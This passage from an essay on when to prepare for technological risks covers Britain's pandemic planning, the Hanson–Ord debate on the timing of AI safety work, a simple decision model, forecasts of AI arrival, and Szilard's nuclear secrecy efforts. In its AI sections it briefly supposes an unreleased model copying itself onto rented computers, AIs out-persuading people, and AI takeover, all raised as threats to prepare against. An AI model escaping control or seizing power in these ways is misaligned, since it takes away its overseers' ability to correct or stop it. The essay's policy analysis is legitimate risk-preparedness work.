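The government based its pandemic spending on the register's influenza entry. By 2013 the health department had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. Tamiflu blocks an enzyme that influenza viruses need and coronaviruses lack, so the drug was no use against COVID-19. The department also stockpiled protective equipment for an influenza pandemic. Hospitals could use the masks and gloves in 2020, but the stockpile had no gowns.

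Testing was a larger gap. People without symptoms spread COVID-19, which Mengesha and colleagues identify as the feature the influenza plans failed to anticipate. Finding those people meant testing widely and tracing their contacts. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, told the Lords that the government should have foreseen the need for community testing. Officials had too few laboratories for community testing and stopped it in March 2020.

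Some of the influenza work did help with COVID-19. A group of scientists that advised the government on modelling pandemic influenza turned to modelling COVID-19. When officials wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, they drew on emergency legislation they had already drafted for an influenza pandemic. The advisers and the draft law were useful because, unlike the Tamiflu, they depended little on which virus arrived.

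Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, published its first findings in July 2024. In *Module 1 report*, which covers the country's preparedness before the pandemic, Hallett (2024) concluded that "too much reliance was placed on a single scenario", as quoted in The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health services, she also criticised the neglect of testing, tracing and isolation, outdated policy documents, and a failure to learn fully from earlier exercises. More than 235,000 people had died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023, and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports her view that better preparation might have avoided some of the human and financial cost, though probably no one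 can say precisely how much.

The stockpile is good evidence for the first premise of the near-term argument, that people know little in advance about what will help. British planners knew a pandemic was coming and spent hundreds of millions of pounds on a drug suited to the kind they expected. That kind could still happen, but the drug was the wrong one for the pandemic that came.

The lack of testing is much weaker evidence for it, because the government had learned a fair amount about what would help and then did too little with it. In 2016 officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The lessons they recorded included the need to choose between quarantine and self-isolation, tell staff what protective equipment to use, and plan how to take samples in the community. All three mattered four years later. Exercise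 Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic that same year, showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, an academic who took part, told the Lords that the EU referendum and Brexit had left a "lack of will" to act on the results.

### Why voters may prefer relief to preparation

Politicians have an electoral reason not to act on such lessons. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

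That figure may be too high, because counties that received preparedness money could have differed from others in ways that also reduced their losses. Using a different method, the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2017) that federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved $6 per dollar spent. This is less than half the earlier figure, but still a very good return.

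Other researchers have disputed whether voters are short-sighted. Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), built a model in which voters cannot easily tell whether a politician spent money on prevention because it was needed or because it benefited favoured interests. Relief spending is easier to judge because the disaster has already happened. In the model, even sensible voters may refuse to reward preparation, so politicians do too little of it.

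British evidence supports the same conclusion, though it comes from testimony rather than election results. The Lords committee concluded that governments have a "traditional disincentive" to spend money on risks that may never materialise, even though prevention is much cheaper than response. It also found that people working on national security and critical infrastructure put far more emphasis on prevention. Voters don't see foiled plots any more than they see averted epidemics, so electoral incentives are unlikely to be the full explanation. Hargreaves gave a separate reason for the short time horizon, defending it as a matter of method.

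To the extent that incentives explain why governments neglect distant technologies, that neglect is very weak evidence about whether preparing for them works. A government that passes up $6 or $15 of savings for each dollar spent would probably neglect distant technologies either way. The savings don't show that early preparation for a new technology is worthwhile, either. Economists can measure what a levee or a stronger roof is worth because floods and hurricanes return often enough, but they have no such record for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

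### What the government has changed

In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords committee's report. That year's assessment used the longer horizon for accidents and natural hazards.

It also dropped chronic risks, the slow and continuous ones such as antimicrobial resistance. These now have their own document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025 alongside a Resilience Action Plan for emergencies of all kinds. Separating them lets officials think about long-term problems without estimating each one's probability over the next five years. The danger is that chronic risks will get a strategy instead of the emergency plan they would get in the main assessment.

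A year later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported that officials had widened the pandemic scenario from influenza to all five routes by which diseases spread. They had also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and used its early findings in a new pandemic strategy. They were reviewing the method of the main assessment so that it could consider several scenarios for a risk, with changes to begin in 2027. This review responds to Hallett's criticism of relying on one scenario, but its stated aims do not include a longer time horizon.

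The most promising reform for unfamiliar risks is the National Capabilities Assessment, which officials use to judge how well the government could respond to emergencies, whatever their cause. They can assess whether the country could evacuate a city, for example, without knowing what would make the evacuation necessary. The 2026 edition covered 23 capabilities and was the first with a team dedicated to challenging its conclusions.

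But the capabilities assessment still depends on the risk assessment. Officials test each capability against planning assumptions, which they derive from the common consequences of the risks already in the main assessment. This helps them prepare for a new risk that would cause a familiar kind of damage, but a risk that would require an unfamiliar capability does not affect the planning assumptions until officials add it to that assessment.

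In November 2026 a second Lords committee wrote in *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026) that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time. Its recommendations include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

### Where AI fits

Britain took the distant risks of AI seriously, at least on paper, before most governments did. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the government's first National AI Strategy, in 2021, acknowledged the long-term risk from AGI whose goals differ from ours.

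The risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. Departments must consider how it could worsen the emergencies they already plan for, and the 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks that AI makes faster and easier to launch. This approach is sensible for AI that makes familiar problems worse, but it fits poorly with a sudden emergency caused by AI itself, when a long-term strategy would not help much. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the computers' owner shut the model down.

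For this reason they call the National Capabilities Assessment the only current British route to preparing for sudden AI emergencies. They tested a way of using it by rating the capabilities governments would need in 28 AI scenarios. They judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated would need advance preparation, because a government could not improvise them in time. This result is suggestive at best, because they had listed 65 capabilities, and no more than two members of their own small team rated each of the 13.

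The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible worlds, including a "Take-off" and a "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their emergencies could happen in at least two of the five, so a minister could not dismiss any of them as outside the range the government already considers plausible. They criticise the scenarios for describing what the world might look like without working out what officials would need to be able to do in it. The scenarios also stop in 2030, no further ahead than the register's five-year horizon.

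In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on other countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

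He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year that nobody in government has the job of working out what each department would need to be able to do in an AI emergency, and the committee could start with that gap.

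## Whether to start now or wait: Robin Hanson and Toby Ord

A minister who accepts every criticism of Britain's risk register could still decide to wait, because listing advanced AI as a risk does not settle whether £1 million spent preparing for it this year would do more good than £1 million spent in 2035. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that most early spending on AI risk is badly timed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, thinks the best time to spend depends on what the money buys.

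### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he objects to starting early. He argues that people will know more later and that the resources they save will have grown, so anyone who wants to start early has to show that AI is an exception. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds that money invested now can pay for far more analysis later than it could today.

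The near-term argument contains both claims, but Hanson says more about why early knowledge is so poor. Engineers planning a nuclear plant spend a lot of time on accidents that never happen, but they need a design to work from. They ask what would follow if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and then they change the design. Most technologies also fail on a small scale first. Nobody had to foresee car crashes, because each one was small and local, and people could study them as they happened. Hanson accepts some exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries should agree never to build, but he doubts that AI poses many problems that people must solve before they can see them.

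Hanson is most critical of field-building, which means training researchers and setting up institutions for a future problem. He argues that people in the year 1000 could not have built a useful field of research on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He concludes that a field is worth building only shortly before it is needed, so its advocates must show that building it would take about as long as the time left.

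The example is persuasive partly because it is so extreme. Nobody in the year 1000 knew that atoms had nuclei, whereas in 2019 researchers could experiment on neural networks, which some of them expected AGI to resemble. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to a later version of the example, set in 1500. It concedes that people then could have done little about 20th-century weapons, but denies that the same is true of AI today. When his interviewers raised the work on neural networks, Hanson did not object to it if such techniques were likely to produce human-level AI within 20 years. But he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, extrapolating from experienced researchers' estimates of how far their own areas had come.

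That forecast now looks badly wrong. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is only 21 years after the interview. If Erdil is right, then by Hanson's own test some of the work he called premature in 2019 began at about the right time. Hanson's reasoning could still be sound for a technology that is a century away.

Early warnings can also do harm. Hanson points out that enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years, so people now dismiss anyone who raises the subject as just a fan. When colonisation becomes possible, the public may take too long to believe it. He fears the same for AI, and would prefer 100 cautious experts without the 100,000 fans. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that nearly everything its author had read on AI safety included the caveat that nobody knows the date. Such caveats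 may not help much if readers remember only the year in the headline. Ord favours far more early work than Hanson does, but he too expects people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction once 2027 arrives.

Hanson would still keep a small group at work, perhaps a dozen people and probably no more than 100, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start, and only people who know the subject can answer. He suggests a system for tracking progress so that everyone else would know when to start.

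### Why lumpy progress matters

Hanson thinks one argument for starting early would succeed if its premise were true. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a single AI might improve so suddenly that it overpowered everyone else before anyone could respond, a scenario known as "foom". If Yudkowsky is right, all useful work has to happen beforehand, and since nobody can predict when this would happen, the work has to be done now.

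Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes in a few large jumps. How lumpy it is can determine whether to prepare now, even when the average forecast stays the same. Suppose the average forecast for AGI is 200 years. If AGI will arrive in one jump that could come in any year, it has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agrees is high enough to act on. If it will arrive through thousands of small improvements, it might take 200 years, give or take 10 percent, and nobody alive today needs to prepare.

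Hanson thinks the second picture is closer to the truth. The most-cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of all its citations, which suggests that most progress comes from many small contributions. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but Hanson considers it no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. In the 2022 essay he adds that jumps in narrow technologies average out across a broad category such as energy or transport. AGI would cover nearly all mental tasks, an even broader category.

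The evidence from citations is weaker than it looks. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* points out that mathematics has the same citation pattern, yet the Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, but until he finished, nobody knew whether those ideas would lead to a proof or how much work remained.

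A bigger problem is that gradual progress can still be too fast. If AGI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, the safety work will be finished five years late, however smoothly AGI arrives. The same reply also describes a scenario in which accidents get a little worse each year for a decade or two, everyone can see them, and none of the proposed fixes works. Hanson's argument holds only if the gradual progress is visible and lasts longer than the preparation.

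Hanson's own choice of what to watch shows how hard it can be to pick a good warning sign. He had studied ratings of how automated about 800 American occupations were and found that what predicted automation had barely changed in 20 years. He suggested continuing the series to catch a break in the trend, but noted that it measured AI's actual effects and was of little use for judging extreme possibilities. ChatGPT appeared three years later. Effects on jobs follow new abilities, sometimes by years, so anyone waiting for this series to change would have lost much of the warning time.

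Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. A government that had relied on superforecasters to decide when to start preparing would have started late.

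### Ord's five factors

Five years before Hanson's interview, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when an hour of work on such risks does the most good. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord identified one reason to work later and four to work earlier.

Ord calls the reason to work later "nearsightedness". A researcher who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She made no mistake given what she knew, but she would have done more good by working later. This is close to Hanson's point about concrete designs. Ord roughly estimated that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than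 a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Course setting means checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them if they are. The sooner this happens, the less effort they waste. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean gaining skills or influence that last. A student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50. Similarly, an organisation that learns to run itself well, or avoids collapse, benefits for as long as it exists.

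Growth is work that produces more work later. Money earning a few percent a year after inflation will pay for twice as many people in two or three decades. Recruiting can bring a higher return, and Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce 100 hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly can lose its values or fall apart, and that recruitment slows once the people most likely to join have joined.

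Serial depth concerns stages that must be done one after another. Adding builders doesn't let a crew start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Some research may be like this, which is a reason to start early. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord recommended spending the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after that. Money and influence keep their value even if the risk turns out to be different from the one people expected. He guessed that work on direction, skills and growth could be worth ten times as much if people did it early, though he presented that figure as merely plausible. He also allowed early research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility or attract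 donors. Those exceptions are so broad that almost any researcher could claim one.

Ord's schedule depended on a forecast. He cited a survey whose median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, and concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. A decade of building capacity would then leave 15 to 25 years for direct work, but six years if the median were 2030.

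An editor of the Effective Altruism Forum recently brought back the forum's copy of the Global Priorities Project essay and asked whether people had divided their effort well since it was written. One reader replied that the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it wanted to solve, and had several times drained resources from projects that were helping it grow. This is only one reader's view, but it suggests that people who accepted Ord's advice had trouble following it.

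Hanson and Ord agree that much early research on specific problems will be misdirected. They disagree about when to recruit and train people. Hanson thinks this only makes sense shortly before the field is needed, while Ord thinks recruiting flexible people is among the best things to do early.

### Wei Dai's replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, drafted an answer to Hanson in 2017. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* lists reasons to hurry that don't require foom and would apply even if progress is gradual. If AIs become far more capable than people, property rights may stop protecting human wealth, whether one AI gets ahead or all of them do. AI that shares human values will probably cost more to build and run, so careful developers may never catch up if careless ones deploy theirs first. AIs could also become very good at changing people's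 beliefs soon after it becomes obvious that controlling AIs is hard. Dai was speculating about machines nobody had built, which is the kind of reasoning Hanson distrusts.

In the comments on the post, Dai argued that people cannot save talent the way they save money. If a researcher doesn't work on AI safety today, that doesn't produce two researchers in 2035. A donor can invest money, but there will be plenty of money once the danger is obvious, and turning it into qualified researchers may be as hard then as it is now. Hanson answered that if nobody can move talent or anything else from one use to another, there is nothing to debate. His point holds for resources in total, but it doesn't show that a philosopher who works on something else this year has saved anything for later.

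Hanson's case also assumes that a large effort later can replace a small one now. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that 50 mediocre physicists could not have invented general relativity, and that 50 Einsteins would not have done it 50 times as fast. Someone else pointed out that separate teams each have their own chance of a breakthrough, so extra teams help when one good idea is enough, as it was for public-key encryption. It is an open question whether AI safety is more like general relativity or public-key encryption, and parts of it may resemble each.

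Dai's most ambitious reply was that the safest ways of building AGI might require answers to hard philosophical problems, which could take a century even if people started at once. If so, starting only when AGI was clearly ten years away would be too late. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people could see the actual systems.

They also disagreed about whether the warning had already come. Dai thought it might have, and cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought the work was urgent even though he considered foom fairly unlikely. Christiano had given a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and 35 percent within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. He added that people funded to research a problem generally say it needs more funding. Dai conceded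 that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades.

Christiano has since shortened his timelines considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted developers to pause.

### A simple model

The dispute is easier to follow with a few more symbols. L is still the lead time, and W is still the warning time but now excludes any years ministers spend debating. T is the time until the technology arrives, and V is the value of being ready by then. Work started now has a chance r0 of still being relevant to the technology that arrives, and work started at the warning has a chance r1. The expected costs in today's money are c0 for starting now and c1 for waiting. P stands for probability.

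An early start succeeds if the technology takes at least L years and the work is relevant. Waiting succeeds if there are at least L years of warning and the work is relevant. So starting now wins if

V × [r0·P(T ≥ L) − r1·P(W ≥ L)] > c0 − c1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a preparation takes five years, V is 100, and there is an 80 percent chance that the technology is at least five years away. Suppose also that early work has a 30 percent chance of being relevant, compared with 90 percent for late work. Before costs, starting now is worth 100 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 24. If there is a 20 percent chance of five years' warning, waiting is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 18, so starting now is better. If the chance is 40 percent, waiting is worth 36 and is better. The two are equal at about 27 percent.

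Costs can change whether it is better to start now or wait. An official who starts now pays sooner, and pays even if the technology never comes. If that makes starting now 7 units more expensive, waiting is also better in the case where it was 6 units behind.

A warning that has not yet come can't give more time than there is between today and the arrival. Waiting is therefore never more likely to finish on time than starting today. It can win only if the later work is cheaper or better aimed, and how much better varies a great deal with the type of work:

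| Preparation needing five years | Relevance of early work (r0) | Value of starting now | Chance of enough warning at which waiting does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 24 | 27% |
| Specific research, using Ord's guess of a tenth | 0.09 | 7.2 | 8% |
| Training flexible staff | 0.7 | 56 | 62% |

The 0.7 for staff is invented, but it helps explain why Ord gives different advice about research and recruitment. Even a small chance of enough warning is a reason to put off specific research, but an official would need to be fairly confident of a warning before putting off staff training.

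Hanson's view implies that P(W ≥ L) is high. If gradual progress made five years' warning 95 percent likely, waiting would be worth about 86 in the main example, and starting now would be worth at most 30. In his year-1000 example, r0 is close to zero, so starting early is worth almost nothing however much warning there is.

If preparation requires Dai's century of philosophy, waiting for a warning is worth nothing, because no plausible warning lasts 100 years. But if there is only a 10 percent chance that AGI takes a century or more, starting now is worth only 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3. Dai is right that starting now is better than waiting, though an official might reasonably prefer a less ambitious preparation that could be ready sooner. Dai himself thought it was worth looking for approaches that would be just as safe without the philosophy.

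Most importantly, the model leaves out the option of doing some of both. Suppose a dozen people watching the field could raise the chance of five years' warning from 20 to 40 percent. The value of waiting would double from 18 to 36, which is more than a full early start is worth. Hanson's small tracking group might then be the best use of resources, and it has to start early to be useful. Early research can also make later research more relevant by showing which ideas fail.

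The model also treats readiness as all or nothing, although even half-trained inspectors would be useful. It leaves out the public's patience, which Hanson thinks early alarms use up. Early work might make officials quicker to act when the warning comes, or slower if they have heard similar warnings before.

It also assumes that r0 does not depend on the arrival date, but early work is probably more relevant if the technology arrives soon and resembles what exists today. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the technology arrives between years 5 and 15, and a 50 percent chance that it arrives later. Early work would have a 60 percent chance of being relevant in the first case and a 12 percent chance in the second. Starting now is still worth 24, but 18 of that comes from the chance of arrival between years 5 and 15.

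### Ord's broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026), which argues that people should adopt a wide range of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves.

Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting early arrival, gives a wide range of dates for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the distribution Ord reproduces, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median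 is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The chance of arrival is 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong period.

These forecasts also keep changing. In three months, Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. Planning for a wide range of dates protects against such revisions better than planning for a single year.

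Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to hear that experts disagree and choose the most convenient date, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible. In the model's terms, he expects P(W ≥ L) to be low for any preparation that takes years, which is the opposite of Hanson's view.

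Yet Ord doesn't conclude that everyone should rush. A book takes about five years from plan to influence, and he gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

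Ord's most useful evidence against Hanson is the field of AI governance. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found this field, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their help. If its founders had waited for ChatGPT in late 2022 and needed the same ten years, the field would have reached its current size in 2032. But it might have grown faster after ChatGPT, since many more people were interested. Ord also chose a successful example, and fields that never became useful are easy to forget.

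Ord wants a portfolio of projects because no single project suits every arrival date. It should include more work for early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. It should also include slower projects that could have a large effect if there is time. Plans for later dates should rely less on today's arrangements. By 2035 the leading companies may have failed, China may make its own advanced chips, and nobody knows who will be in the White House.

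### How much weight early arrival deserves

How much the portfolio should favour early dates depends on where effort makes the most difference. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this leverage and distinguishes it from the likelihood of each date. Many people in AI safety assume that early dates have the most leverage, since fewer people are ready for them and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045.

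A later arrival date leaves more time for resources to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would be two to six times as large. People would also understand the problem better. But governments and other donors would probably be doing more by then, so each extra researcher would matter less.

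Forethought also asks how much good it does to prevent an AI takeover, which depends on how well things go afterwards. Very early arrival might let a handful of people seize power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up. Two of its researchers each estimated the value of a future without a takeover and found it about 30 to 50 percent higher if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. On those figures, someone should focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 percent more in that case than with a 2035 arrival. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects can absorb only so much money in a year or two. People working to improve the future in other ways might do best to plan for 2045.

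The estimates deserve little trust because the two researchers' figures for the same date differ by a factor of three to five, and Forethought says that repeating the exercise on another day could easily put 2027 ahead. The distinction between researchers and donors is more reliable, since it depends mainly on how quickly each group can do something useful.

The commenter who urged people to concentrate on early arrival also objects that work for early dates transfers well to late ones, while work for late dates transfers less well to early ones. A team that tests today's models for dangerous abilities will still have useful skills in 2040 if AGI is slow to arrive, but a programme that produces its first graduates in 2034 won't help if AGI comes in 2028. If this is generally true, preparing for early arrival is the safer choice even for someone who thinks late arrival more likely.

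This is true of only some work. Forethought agrees that research aimed at early dates builds a community that can move on to other problems. But a detailed plan for using today's safety techniques at today's leading companies may be useless once either has changed. Some preparations for later dates also have to start now because they take years, such as helping AI safety research to develop in China or supporting politicians who are still in junior offices. Running an excellent testing team in the meantime would not make up for starting them late.

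Most of this dispute is among people who already work on AI risk. Ord thinks they may be planning too much around early arrival, while the rest of the world has hardly prepared for it. His advice could therefore lead a safety researcher to start a project that needs five years, and a government minister to look for something that could be ready by 2028.

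## Leo Szilard's secrecy campaign and a survey of twenty early efforts

Hanson and Ord argue mostly from models and guesses. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, is a real example of someone who started early. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the atomic bomb, and later tried to keep the research out of German hands. His earliest efforts achieved very little, although writers often cite him as proof that foresight works. The restraint he wanted finally took hold within a few weeks in 1940.

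### The 1933 idea and the secret patent

Szilard had fled Germany when Hitler took power and was living in London. He realised that if an atom released two neutrons (uncharged particles from its nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, they could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. A large enough lump of such an element would release enormous energy. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) notes that this was five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium's. Szilard didn't know which element would work, or whether any would.

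In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent and asked the government to keep it secret. The War Office turned him down. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

The patent described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the patent's main example needed pairs of bound neutrons, which nobody had observed, to pass back and forth between carbon and beryllium. That chain would never grow. In another version, beryllium released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but the reaction would have used more energy than it gave off. Szilard named uranium and thorium in an early draft but cut the passage. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to dismiss him as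 something of a crank.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told the MIRI researcher Katja Grace that Szilard sought a patent because he wanted British officials to fund the research, and never expected it to stop the Germans. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents his motive as less certain, but concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military.

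In December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium, and he cancelled the request. After five years of thinking about chain reactions, he knew at once to ask how many neutrons the split released.

### The attempt of 1939

By then Szilard was in New York, where he urged physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy, answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means they might die of it.

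The other person likely to look for the neutrons was Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He and Szilard had corresponded before, and Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of his laboratory. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to warn him that fission might lead to bombs, and said he would cable if the Americans decided to hold back their results. Szilard then borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. He and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon in March, and Fermi's team found them too.

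Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy, and Fermi, who hated the idea, accepted that he was in the minority and asked the journal to delay publication. But the French physicists had heard nothing more from Szilard and had just published their own discovery that fission releases neutrons.

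Szilard and his friends still hoped to hide how many neutrons each fission released. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promptly agreed to support the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr also went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

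The French refused. They first cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot answered that he wanted to publish. Weart also attributes the refusal to their fear of losing credit for the discovery, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. He adds that, as far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and that Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. In a letter later that April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but said it had to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

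That condition was fair, since any one laboratory that broke the agreement could reveal the secret and take the credit. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The restraint of 1940

Szilard next approached the American government. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee, which did almost nothing. When Szilard raised the issue of secrecy with the committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

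Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He persuaded a student to hold back a thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard. He used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors and ask them to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that sensitive papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without government help. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have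 opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

Breit's scheme protected scientists' claims to have made a discovery first, much as Weisskopf's had. But Breit had official standing that Szilard lacked, and German troops were overrunning France.

### Whether the graphite secret mattered

The most famous secret from this period concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found the number encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the department head, took Szilard's side.

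In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, got a much higher figure, and concluded that graphite would not work. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats, this left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos kept interrupting. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

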